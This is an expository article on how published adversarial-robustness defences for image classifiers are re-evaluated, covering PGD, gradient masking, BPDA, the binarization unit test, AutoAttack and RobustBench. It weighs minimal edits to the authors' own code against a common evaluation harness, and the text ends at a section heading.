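# Testing published defences with their authors' own code: small modifications and fair comparison

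## How a robustness claim is tested, and what gets reused

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for improving it, called defences, and a paper that proposes a defence normally reports how well the defended model performed under attack. But stronger attacks later broke most published defences, according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022).

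Someone who doubts a reported figure seldom writes code from scratch, because the authors have often released a reference implementation, which is working code for the method in their paper, and a checkpoint, which is a saved set of trained model weights. The doubter changes or adds to that code, runs it, and gets a new figure. Whether the new figure is fair to the defence depends on what changed, and this is hard to judge without knowing how such figures are produced.

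### Adversarial examples and the threat model

A classifier f assigns a label to an image x, whose correct label is y. An adversarial example is an altered image x′ that is close to x but that f labels as something other than y. The threat model sets limits on what an attacker may know and change, including how close x′ must be to x. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Tests of image classifiers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence.

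The usual limit on capability is a cap, ε, on how far any single pixel value may move: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. The images that satisfy this condition make up the ε-ball around x, which is really a cube because distance is measured with the ℓ∞ norm. A common choice is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most code rescales these to lie between 0 and 1, so 8/255, or about 0.031, is eight brightness steps. A value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. All the values may move at once, and people often cannot see the difference.

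An attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model that the defence's authors stated. Carlini and colleagues say it is useful to find adversarial examples outside that model, but they do not count this as a break, because the authors never claimed that the defence would resist them.

### How an attack searches the ball

The ball holds far too many images to try one by one, so attacks search it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to train models and to test them. It runs as follows:

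1. Start from a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project: put any value that has left the permitted range back at the nearest permitted one.
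5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model mislabels the result.

In symbols, one round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. With ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 100 might start at 105, go to 107 and then to 109, before the projection returns it to 108.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the differences between attacks came from how well each one searched for changes that cause errors.

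True robust accuracy is the share of images that have no adversarial example anywhere in the ball. An attack that finds one proves that the image is not robust, but a failed attack does not prove that it is. For a defence with fixed outputs, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and adding attacks can lower it but not raise it.

Different attacks also fail on different images. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images. Attack A leaves 600 of them correctly classified and attack B leaves 550, but only 500 survive both, because A breaks 50 images that B does not. A tester who had only attack A would report 60%. Adding B, and counting an image as lost when either attack breaks it, lowers the result to 50% for the same model. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image in this way rather than reporting the result of the single best attack, which here would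 be 55%.

Randomised defences need more careful testing. If a model gets an image wrong one time in ten, a tester who tries ten times and keeps the worst result will usually record a failure, partly by chance.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

When an attack finds nothing, either the ball contains no adversarial example or the attack was too weak to find the one that is there. Zimmermann and colleagues build their paper on this ambiguity. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) link six causes of weak attacks to steps of the search. The gradient may not exist, or it may be so noisy that following it leads nowhere. The search may stop too early or take steps of the wrong size, or it may get stuck in a flat region. It may run against a simplified stand-in for the defence and produce images that do not fool the real one. Some programs also pass through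 an adversarial example but return a later point that isn't one.

Gradient masking is a property of a model or its code that hides useful gradients from an attack without making the model robust. Rounding can cause it. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The usual loss, cross-entropy, first converts the logits into probabilities p, and its gradient is (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, where z stands for the logits and the sum runs over the wrong classes. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes no decision, but it can make the computer round the correct class's probability to 1 and the others to 0. Every term in the gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10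 model. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which also changes no decision, gave a much more accurate measurement.

Other defences mask gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. One was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient.

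Athalye and colleagues got round this with the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how that output depends on the input. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the component that has no useful gradient with a smooth function that resembles it. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump with a ramp. For a component that cleans up an image and returns nearly the same one, the identity function is often good enough. Against a thermometer-encoded model without adversarial training (training on attacked images), the defence authors' own attack had reduced accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031, and BPDA reduced it to 0%. Using the smooth function on both passes worked far less well against this defence and not at all against another.

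An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works, and is limited only by the threat model. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

Some checks can catch a weak attack. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that does not. With no limit on the perturbation, every attack should succeed every time. A limit of ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale is enough to turn any image solid grey, so if a model still beats random guessing there, the attack is too weak. Passing these checks rules out only known faults, as Pintor and colleagues say of their own indicators.

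### What a third party reuses, and where an edit lands

The evaluation pipeline is everything between a model and its reported score. A third party can reuse or replace any part of it.

| Part | What it settles | Example of an edit | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing and defence code | How an input becomes an output | Using a different image-cleaning model | The defence |
| Checkpoint | The exact weights under test | Retraining from the published recipe | The defence |
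| Attack code | Loss, starting point, update rule | A BPDA gradient for one component | The attack |
| Attack hyperparameters | Number and size of steps, restarts | 75 steps of PGD instead of 20 | The attack |
| Success check | Which outputs count as failures | Requiring ten wrong answers out of ten | The measurement |
| Averaging | Which images enter the figure | Leaving out images that the model got wrong before any attack | The measurement |

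The table does not include the value of ε because ε is part of the threat model, so a tester who changes it is testing a different claim.

Editing a defence changes the system being tested, and if the edit is not faithful, the defence's authors can reply that nobody has tested their method. PixelDefend, for example, cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues replaced the original generative model, a PixelCNN, with the related PixelCNN++ because a trained PixelCNN++ was available. They measured 9% accuracy, where the defence's authors had claimed 46%. The gap is wide enough to be persuasive, but strictly speaking the 9% is for a close variant of the published defence.

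The file that contains an edit doesn't reliably show whether the edit changes the attack or the defence. BPDA may require new lines in the middle of the defence's code, and dividing the logits changes the model's last layer, but both are edits to the attack because the defence still labels every image as it did before. The practical check is to run the unmodified defence on the adversarial examples that the edited code produced.

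Because of this check, an edit to the attack cannot similarly make a defence look weaker than it is. An image inside the ball that the original code mislabels is a counterexample, however the attacker found it. The risks are that the edit takes the attack outside the threat model, or accidentally weakens it and makes the defence look stronger than it is. Zimmermann and colleagues found such an accident in the original evaluation of EMPIR, a defence that combines several networks. The attack itself worked, but the evaluation code set it to push images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes.

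Changing how results are measured can change the reported accuracy even when the defence and the attack's search stay the same. In the original evaluation of a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, Pintor and colleagues found that for 23% of the images the attack had passed through an adversarial example but returned a harmless point. If the best point is recorded instead of the last, those images count as failures of the defence. Against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, Athalye and colleagues got 0% accuracy at ε = 0.031, but the figure was somewhere below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the model gave ten wrong answers out of ten. Papers also differ on whether to include images that the model got wrong before the attack. The 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported would be about 52% without those images. Any of these rules can be justified,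 but it is unfair to compare figures measured under different rules and attribute the difference to the defence.

Re-evaluations often combine different kinds of modification. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the code for a defence by Sarkar and colleagues did not freeze the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. They froze the layers and also raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. Robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. They report one result for both changes, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from the repair and how much from the longer search.

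### Two meanings of "fair"

Third parties disagree about how much of the original evaluation they should change. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the authors' code and hyperparameters and modified as little as they could when they added their binarization test, which plants a known adversarial example in a modified copy of a defence and checks whether the attack finds it. Croce and Hein want one shared program that runs the same attacks on every defence, and they offer AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as the minimum. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, who broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), hold that nobody can automate adaptive attacks and that the evaluator has to rewrite the attack for each defence.

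Part of this disagreement is over what "fair" means. It can mean testing every defence with the same attack, settings and counting rules. It can also mean making an equally strong attempt to break each defence, even if that takes a different attack each time.

Testing two defences with the same attack can make a broken one look strong. Pintor and colleagues ran one self-tuning version of PGD with two loss functions. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 99% on defensive distillation, a training method that happens to make gradients numerically unstable, and 3% on a defence that tries to detect adversarial inputs. With a loss based on differences between logits, it was 0% on distillation and 68% on the detector. Attacks that the researchers had repaired for each defence reduced robust accuracy to 1% on both.

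RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models in 2022 and listed two figures for each: its accuracy under AutoAttack, a common set of attacks, and its lowest known accuracy from any evaluation. If the second figure is lower, somebody has found a stronger attack on that model than AutoAttack. If the two are equal, the defence may be sound, or nobody may have tried very hard to break it.

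## The case for keeping the authors' code and changing little

Suppose a tester reimplements a published defence in another codebase and breaks it with an attack that failed in the paper. The defence's authors can reply that the reimplementation contains a mistake, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. That reply doesn't work if the tester ran the authors' own code and settings.

Zimmermann and colleagues added the binarization test to the code of thirteen defences and tried to change as little of that code as possible, a practice called minimal integration. The case for it is that the original code, good or bad, is the best record of what each defence's authors did, so a failure in that code is a failure of their evaluation rather than of someone else's reimplementation.

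### Why the original code matters

Many details that determine a robustness figure are in the code but not in the paper. A paper usually gives ε and the number of attack steps, but is much less likely to mention which label the attack pushes away from or whether the normalisation layers were frozen. Zimmermann and colleagues found a mistake of each kind. They point out that readers who do not study the evaluation code have few other chances to spot a flawed evaluation.

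A port can hide mistakes in the original code. Whoever writes it will probably code the affected lines correctly, without knowing that the original contains an error. The port then gives a lower accuracy than the paper reports, and nobody can say why. A tester who has the original code can first reproduce the published figure, then change one thing and measure the effect.

Zimmermann and colleagues also argue that people should assume a defence is not robust until its authors show otherwise. They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A critic can reject a claimed proof that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check) by finding an error in it, without having to prove that P = NP. Critics of defences, however, have normally had to produce adversarial examples before anyone accepts that a defence is broken. The researchers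 think a flaw in the evaluation should be enough to withdraw confidence in the defence.

To show that a published defence fails, a critic needs to test the authors' own code. A failure in a reimplementation may come from an error the critic introduced, which would not count against the original defence.

The comparison with proofs has limits. A valid proof establishes its conclusion, but a defence that withstands a good attack may still fail against a better one. A flaw in an evaluation means that nobody yet has good grounds for calling the defence strong, but, as Zimmermann and colleagues say themselves, it does not show that the defence is weak.

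### How the binarization test works

To show that an evaluation is flawed without breaking the defence, a tester needs a case where the right answer is known. The binarization test creates one by modifying a copy of the defended model so that it contains a known adversarial example. If the authors' attack misses this example, its failure on the original model is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

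Most image classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor, f\*, is every layer except the last, and it turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, or readout, computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of those features. For each test image x_c, the test goes through these steps:

1. Keep f\* and its weights, and set the readout aside.
2. Draw two sets of altered copies of x_c at random. The inner set is Xᵢ = {x_c} ∪ {x̂ : d(x_c, x̂) < ξ·ε}, with Nᵢ random copies, and the boundary set is X_b = {x̂ : d(x_c, x̂) = ε}, with N_b copies. Here d is the distance between two images, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that leaves a gap between the sets.
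3. Compute the features of every copy and train a new linear readout, g, to give inner points the label 0 and boundary points the label 1. If g cannot label all of them correctly, skip this image.
4. Rescale the weights of g so that its logits cover about the same range as the original model's logits.
5. Run the authors' attack on the combined model h = g ∘ f\*, starting from x_c. The attack succeeds if it finds any point in the ε-ball that h labels 1.
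6. Run a random search on h as well, and record whether it succeeds.

The test score is the share of images on which the authors' attack succeeds. Every image has at least one adversarial example, so a perfect attack would score 1.0. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

A CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, and each value can change by at most eight brightness steps. In most of their tests the researchers used 999 random inner points and one boundary point. If ξ is 0.95, each value at an inner point changes by a random amount of up to 7.6 steps. They took the boundary point from a corner of the cube, where every value changes by exactly eight steps, some up and some down. A value of 100 might become 103.1 at one inner point, 95.4 at another and 108 at the boundary point.

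The feature extractor turns the frog and its 1,000 altered copies into 1,001 lists of features. The new readout must separate the boundary copy from all the others with a flat surface. If it can, the boundary copy is an adversarial example for h by construction, because it lies within the permitted distance of the frog and has a different label, whether or not it still looks like a frog. The authors' attack then searches within that distance and may return the boundary copy or any other point with the label 1. The researchers repeated this for 512 CIFAR-10 images, with a new readout for each. An attack that succeeded on 500 of the 512 would score 0.98.

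The random search checks whether the test is too easy. It tries 400 points, half from anywhere in the cube and half from its corners. If it finds an adversarial example nearly as often as the attack does, a high score is weak evidence that the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted how hard the planted example was to find.

The result on h is some evidence about the original model because the two share a feature extractor. Noisy or vanishing gradients usually arise in those layers, so an attack on h has to deal with them too. The rescaling in step 4 has a similar purpose. An attack that would fail on the original because of very large logits should also fail on h.

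These steps apply however the attack works, whether it uses gradients, only the model's outputs, or adversarial examples made for another model. The indicators that Pintor and colleagues proposed are less general because they monitor the steps of a gradient-based search.

Zimmermann and colleagues call their method a unit test, the software engineer's term for a small check that one component works. The method deliberately plants adversarial examples. Shan and colleagues had earlier built a defence that planted weaknesses as bait, to detect attackers who exploited them. Later attacks broke that defence, and it became one of the thirteen in the study.

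Some models do not end in a linear layer, so their new readout has to copy the original mechanism. A defence by Verma and Swami combines the outputs of several readouts, so the researchers trained several two-class readouts. A defence by Pang and colleagues gives each class a fixed reference vector, or prototype, and predicts the class whose prototype is nearest. Here the researchers assigned one prototype to the inner points and another to the boundary point, and retrained the layer that maps features to prototypes. They thought nearest-neighbour classifiers could also be converted, but that classifiers built on generative models might be hard or impossible to convert.

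### Defences that detect attacks

Three of the thirteen defences add a detector, which rejects inputs that look manipulated. An attack on such a defence must fool the classifier and get past the detector, so the test has to check both. Zimmermann and colleagues split the test into a regular and an inverted version.

In the regular version, the planted example must pass the detector, so the researchers draw boundary points until one does, without changing the detector. They also add a third set of points, X_r = {x̂ : d(x_c, x̂) = η·ε} with η > 1, which lie outside the ball, carry the label 1 and also pass the detector. Some attacks need these points because they imitate the features of a harmless image from another class, and a two-class problem built around a single frog image has no such image. The researchers placed the points at 1.75ε, which is 14 brightness steps when ε is eight.

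An attack could pass the regular version while ignoring the detector, because the authors tuned their detector for the original ten-class problem and it may rarely reject anything in the new one. The inverted version catches this by reversing the detector's decision. The planted example is now one that the detector rejects, and the attack succeeds only if it finds a point that both fools the classifier and triggers the detector. An attack that uses the detector's output can aim for rejection as easily as for acceptance, but one that ignores the detector gets the required decision only by luck, and is unlikely to do so in both versions. An attack has to pass both, so the lower of the two scores decides the result.

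### What changes in the host code

Minimal integration is possible because the test touches very little of the evaluation pipeline.

| Part of the pipeline | What the test does with it |
|---|---|
| Image preprocessing | Keeps it |
| All layers before the last | Keeps them, with the authors' weights |
| Last layer | Replaces it with a two-class readout, trained afresh for each image |
| Detector, if there is one | Keeps it; the inverted version reverses its decision |
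| Attack code and hyperparameters | Keeps them, but points the attack at the two-class model |
| Correct label | Replaces it with class 0 |
| Reported figure | Replaces robust accuracy with the share of successful attacks |

The host code therefore needs only two changes. The model must return the features that go into its last layer, and the attack must accept any model the test passes to it.

Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, has an unofficial copy of the released code. It includes two scripts for VOneNet, an image classifier whose first layers imitate the brain's primary visual cortex. VOneNet is not one of the thirteen defences, but the scripts show what the test looks like inside somebody else's code.

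One script measures VOneNet's accuracy under attack. For each batch of images, it can replace some of VOneNet's components with smooth or non-random versions, which give the attack better gradients. After running the attack, it restores the original components and checks whether the model labels the attacked images correctly, so the measured accuracy is that of the original VOneNet.

The other script runs the binarization test and reuses most of that loop unchanged. The main difference is that the loop is now a function that takes a model as input, whereas the first script always attacks VOneNet itself. The script passes this function, the model and the images to a single routine, which runs the whole test and can call the attack on each two-class model it builds.

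The change to the model is even smaller. One version of VOneNet uses a standard ResNet for its later layers. In the released code, this ResNet has a "features_only" option that skips the last layer. The option is off by default, so code that does not turn it on gets the same outputs as before. Another classifier in the release has the same option, even though it also has a "feature" mode that returns the same numbers. The researchers presumably added the duplicate so that the test could call every model in the same way. The two other networks that VOneNet can use in place of the ResNet do not have the option, so the researchers seem to have edited only what they needed.

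Other files look like the original authors' work, included in full. Hugging Face's copy contains a training script for error-correcting output codes, the technique behind Verma and Swami's defence, and the comment at the top still has instructions on which lines to uncomment.

In the README of the official release, Zimmermann and colleagues again say that they made only minimal modifications, but they do not list them there. To confirm this, a reader has to compare each codebase with its original. The VOneNet scripts make the claim believable but do not prove it for all thirteen defences. Defences with unusual readouts or detectors must have needed more work than one extra option.

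The study's own paper illustrates why running code is safer than rebuilding a method from its description. In the main text, ξ sets how far the inner points may lie from the image, and η sets the distance of the points outside the ball. The appendix gives η = 0.05 and ξ = 1.75, evidently with the symbols swapped. Swapping them back would keep the inner points within 0.05ε of the image. But the appendix describes 0.05 as the gap between inner and boundary points, which would allow inner points up to 0.95ε from the image, and it also says that they come from the whole cube. The pseudocode for detectors also contains an error: it defines 1 as the output for a rejected image, then keeps boundary points whose output is 1, although the regular version needs points that the detector accepts. Someone porting the test from the paper would have to guess what the researchers meant and could easily generate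 the wrong kind of point.

### Eleven failures out of thirteen

The original evaluations of eleven of the thirteen defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to break the other two, by Sarkar and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and did so after seeing the test results. The evaluations of the remaining two defences passed the test but were also flawed, and other researchers had already broken both defences.

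On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the test could have prevented the publication of eleven flawed defences. This is plausible, but for most of the thirteen defences they tested, they already knew whether the defence worked. They were in a reviewer's position, without that knowledge, only for the defences by Sarkar and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. The test correctly flagged both, which is encouraging but is only two cases.

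The sample also had no sound defences, because a stronger attack lowered robust accuracy by at least 12% for all thirteen. The study therefore does not show how often a good evaluation of a truly robust model would fail the test. The closest substitute is to run the test on the stronger attacks, which worked. Among the eleven defences whose original evaluations failed the test, the stronger attack passed it for seven and failed it for four.

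The four failures do not cast doubt on the breaks, because an adversarial example is valid however weak the attack that found it. Two of the four attacks came from AutoAttack's collection, and nobody had adapted them to the defence. The researchers who wrote a third had said that it could be improved. A low score for a successful attack suggests that a better one might lower the accuracy further, but a low score is more serious when the attack found nothing, because the authors' claim of robustness rests on that attack.

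### The two defences that nobody had broken

Sarkar and colleagues proposed a training method in which a teacher model guides the classifier through a curriculum. In the binarization test, their attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one.

Because of this score, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a cause in the code and found the unfrozen batch-normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts the average of the current batch of images from its inputs, divides by their standard deviation, and keeps a running record of both numbers. After training, developers normally freeze the layer so that it uses the stored record, and each image's output no longer depends on the rest of the batch. In this evaluation, the layers still computed new statistics from each batch. Each PGD step changed the images and therefore the statistics, so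 each gradient was computed for a model that had changed slightly by the next step.

With the layers frozen and the longer search, the test score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The researchers made both changes at once. Running the attack with frozen layers and 20 steps, and again with unfrozen layers and 75 steps, would have separated their effects and shown how small an edit was enough to overturn the published result. The defence is broken either way, but if freezing the layers was enough by itself, the authors had chosen a suitable attack and a bug had disabled it. If the extra steps were needed too, the attack was also too short.

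A tester who loaded the same checkpoint into new code would probably have frozen the layers as a matter of routine, and might well have measured a very low accuracy, perhaps sooner than Zimmermann and colleagues did. But Sarkar and colleagues would then have had no explanation for why the tester's figure differed from their own by almost 60 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues proposed a detector that measures how much each part of an input contributes to the classifier's output, and reported a robust accuracy of 99%. Their attack tried to fool the classifier but ignored the detector. It scored 0.26 in the regular test and 0.63 in the inverted one. These scores fit an attack that leaves detection to chance, since their sum of 0.89 is roughly what one would expect if the attack fooled the classifier about nine times in ten and the detector caught most of those cases. This is only a rough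 reading, because the two tests plant different examples.

No small repair would have fixed this attack, so Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new one. It used PGD to raise the classifier's loss while also making the image's features as similar as possible to those of a harmless image, so that the detector would accept it. It scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy to below 12%.

In both cases the test first showed, with the authors' attack unchanged, that the evaluation could not be trusted. After that, one defence needed a repair and a longer search, and the other needed a new attack. Small edits were enough to show that Yang and colleagues had not supported their claim, but not that the claim was false.

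### Keeping the authors' bugs

The main objection to this practice is that a tester who keeps the authors' code also keeps their bugs. Reproducing a figure shows that the code produces it, but not that the figure is right. If Zimmermann and colleagues had only rerun the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues, they would have got another figure near 60%, just as wrong as the first.

The binarization test is meant to expose such bugs. It checks whether a particular evaluation could have found an adversarial example, and the bugs are part of that evaluation. A tester who fixed the batch-normalisation layers first would be testing an evaluation that nobody had published, and might give it a good score. The tester should therefore run the test on the authors' code as it stands, look for the cause if the evaluation fails, and only then make repairs and measure the accuracy again.

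This is a good reply, but it covers only the bugs that the test can detect. EMPIR, the defence whose evaluation code pushed images away from the predicted label instead of the correct one, got a perfect score. The two-class model always labels the unaltered image correctly, so the predicted and correct labels are the same in the test, and the bug has no effect. Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as an integration bug, because the attack works but the surrounding code calls it with the wrong input. Tests of single components often miss such faults, so somebody still has to read the code or attack the defence in another way.

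The method also requires the authors to have released code that still runs, so those who release nothing avoid this kind of scrutiny. The tester also has to learn a new codebase for every defence. Zimmermann and colleagues report using about 2,500 GPU hours for the whole study, but not how long it took people to understand the thirteen codebases.

They hoped that defence authors, who know their own code, would take over much of this work. The paper advises defence authors to design such tests to suit their own claims, particularly when a defence has an unusual architecture. There is a little evidence about how far the released code has spread. In April 2025, almost three years after its release, the official GitHub repository had 18 stars, which users give to projects they like, and three forks, which are copies that users make to modify. Both numbers are small, but they would not include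 anyone who wrote their own version of the test from the paper.

The reply about bugs is weakest when the aim is to compare defences. If one team's code stops an attack from working and another's does not, running both unchanged gives two accuracies that should not be ranked against each other. The binarization test can indicate that one of the accuracies is unreliable, but it cannot show what a sound evaluation would have measured.

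## The case for one common harness

A common harness is a shared program that runs many defences or attacks under the same settings. Its supporters first point to comparisons between defences, which minimal integration handles worst. If each paper uses its own attack and its own code, a difference between two scores may come from the defences, the attacks or the code, and readers cannot tell which.

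Croce and Hein measured how misleading such comparisons can be by running AutoAttack on models from 35 defence papers. Twenty-five of those models had the same threat model, CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255, so they can be ranked both by the figures in their own papers and by AutoAttack's.

| Defence | Accuracy in its own paper | Rank | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
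| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 56.30% | 9 | 56.03% | 2 |

Some papers used only part of the test set, so the ranking by published figures is rough, but that can't explain a fall of 40 percentage points. The defences by Zhang and Xu and by Wang and Zhang ranked highest because the attacks in their papers missed so many adversarial examples. Alayrac and colleagues attacked their own model almost as strongly as AutoAttack did, so it ranked ninth by published figures.

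The strongest form of the argument is that a ranking is meaningful only if every defence is tested with the same data, attacks, budgets and success check. Otherwise, the defences that their own authors test least carefully get the best scores.

### An early attempt at Tsinghua

Researchers who share code must still choose which settings to share. In 2020, Dong, Fu and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, built a platform called RealSafe because existing attack libraries could not run all the comparisons they wanted. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, they used it to run 15 attacks on 16 models and found that the models' ranking could change with the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps.

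In their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, the ranking of defences often depends on the attack. Under an attack that takes a single gradient step, an ensemble defence called ADP kept 56.0% accuracy and a provable defence called Convex kept 36.6%. Under an attack that takes many steps, ADP fell to 12.2% and Convex only to 34.3%. RSE, which adds random noise inside the network, scored 23.5% against the many-step attack, far below the 48.3% of the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues. Against an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, RSE scored 79.7% and the Mądry model 65.5%. Against another attack that sees only those outputs, both scored 48.6%.

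Dong and colleagues concluded that a single configuration cannot show that one defence is more robust than another. They recommended plotting two curves for each model, one of accuracy against ε and one of accuracy against the number of steps or queries.

A shared harness makes measurements consistent, but they can all be too high if the attacks are too weak, and the curves do not help with this. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) objected that the Tsinghua benchmark left out some of the best attacks and defences and sometimes measured higher robustness than the original papers had. The model by Mądry and colleagues is probably one such case. The lowest accuracy Dong and colleagues list for it in these tests is 48.3%, but Mądry and colleagues had already reduced it to 45.8%.

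### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein wanted an attack that was strong on most models and left the tester nothing to adjust. AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings every time:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It uses the cross-entropy loss and runs for 100 steps.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
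3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that gives the image a chosen wrong label, again with nine targets.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients, and may query the model 5,000 times.

Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and a value that works on one model may fail on another. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. It checks progress at shortening intervals, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step size did not change then. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

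The new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), deals with the scaling problem that can blind cross-entropy. In its basic form it is

L = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the three largest logits are 9, 6 and 3, and the correct class has the 9. The loss is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 gives −3,000/6,000, which is still −0.5, so the attack keeps a usable gradient.

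The four attacks run in sequence, and each one tries only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this in the RobustBench README with 50 images and a shortened AutoAttack. The model labels 46 of them correctly before any attack. APGD with cross-entropy breaks 19, which leaves 27. APGD with the DLR loss then breaks one more, so 26 of the 50 survive and robust accuracy is 52%. A simple PGD attack on the same images had given 58%.

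Using four different attacks protects against the failure of any one. On a model by Pang and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, but targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to zero. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB did not reduce accuracy from 79.28%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

For 48 of 49 models with fixed outputs, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the paper's figure, which came from an attack that needed much more computation. This is good evidence for a common harness, because one set of attacks, with no adjustment for any defence, almost always did better than the original evaluations by the people who knew each defence best.

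### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. Its maintainers ask for a public paper and a checkpoint, which the maintainers may keep private, and run the evaluation themselves. They accept a score without a checkpoint only temporarily and mark it as unverified. They also fix the data and the perturbation budget. CIFAR-10 models are tested at ε = 8/255, and ImageNet models are tested at ε = 4/255 on the same 5,000 images.

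The maintainers exclude three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradients are mostly zero, such as thermometer encoding. Gradient attacks fail on them, and the usual remedy, BPDA, needs a replacement function chosen for each defence.
- Models with random outputs. Noise weakens standard attacks, and since the same image can get different labels on different runs, robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
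- Models that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Computing gradients through that process is very hard or very expensive.

Croce and Hein had already written a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages 20 gradient computations at each step. They ran nine tests on six models, using the values of ε from the original papers, and every test found lower accuracy than those papers had reported. RobustBench's maintainers still thought the method too unreliable to rank such defences, because researchers had shown that averaging gradients is not always enough.

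The harness's ranking is reliable partly because it excludes the difficult cases. This is a considerable drawback, because the excluded designs are the most likely to fool a standard attack, and so the ones for which outsiders most need a trustworthy figure. Croce and colleagues admit that the exclusions could bias research towards defences that fit the rules, and they promise to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

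RobustBench flags doubtful scores among the models it accepts. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should rarely find much that the gradient attacks missed. If it lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2%, AutoAttack prints a warning and the leaderboard flags the entry. The maintainers based this rule on their experience with k-Winners-Take-All. The defence's paper had claimed 52.4% accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and accuracy fell to 7.40% when the maintainers ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one.

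Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed model can submit the result to RobustBench. RobustBench shows it in a column for the best known robust accuracy and ranks the models by that column.

### What changes when a model moves into a harness

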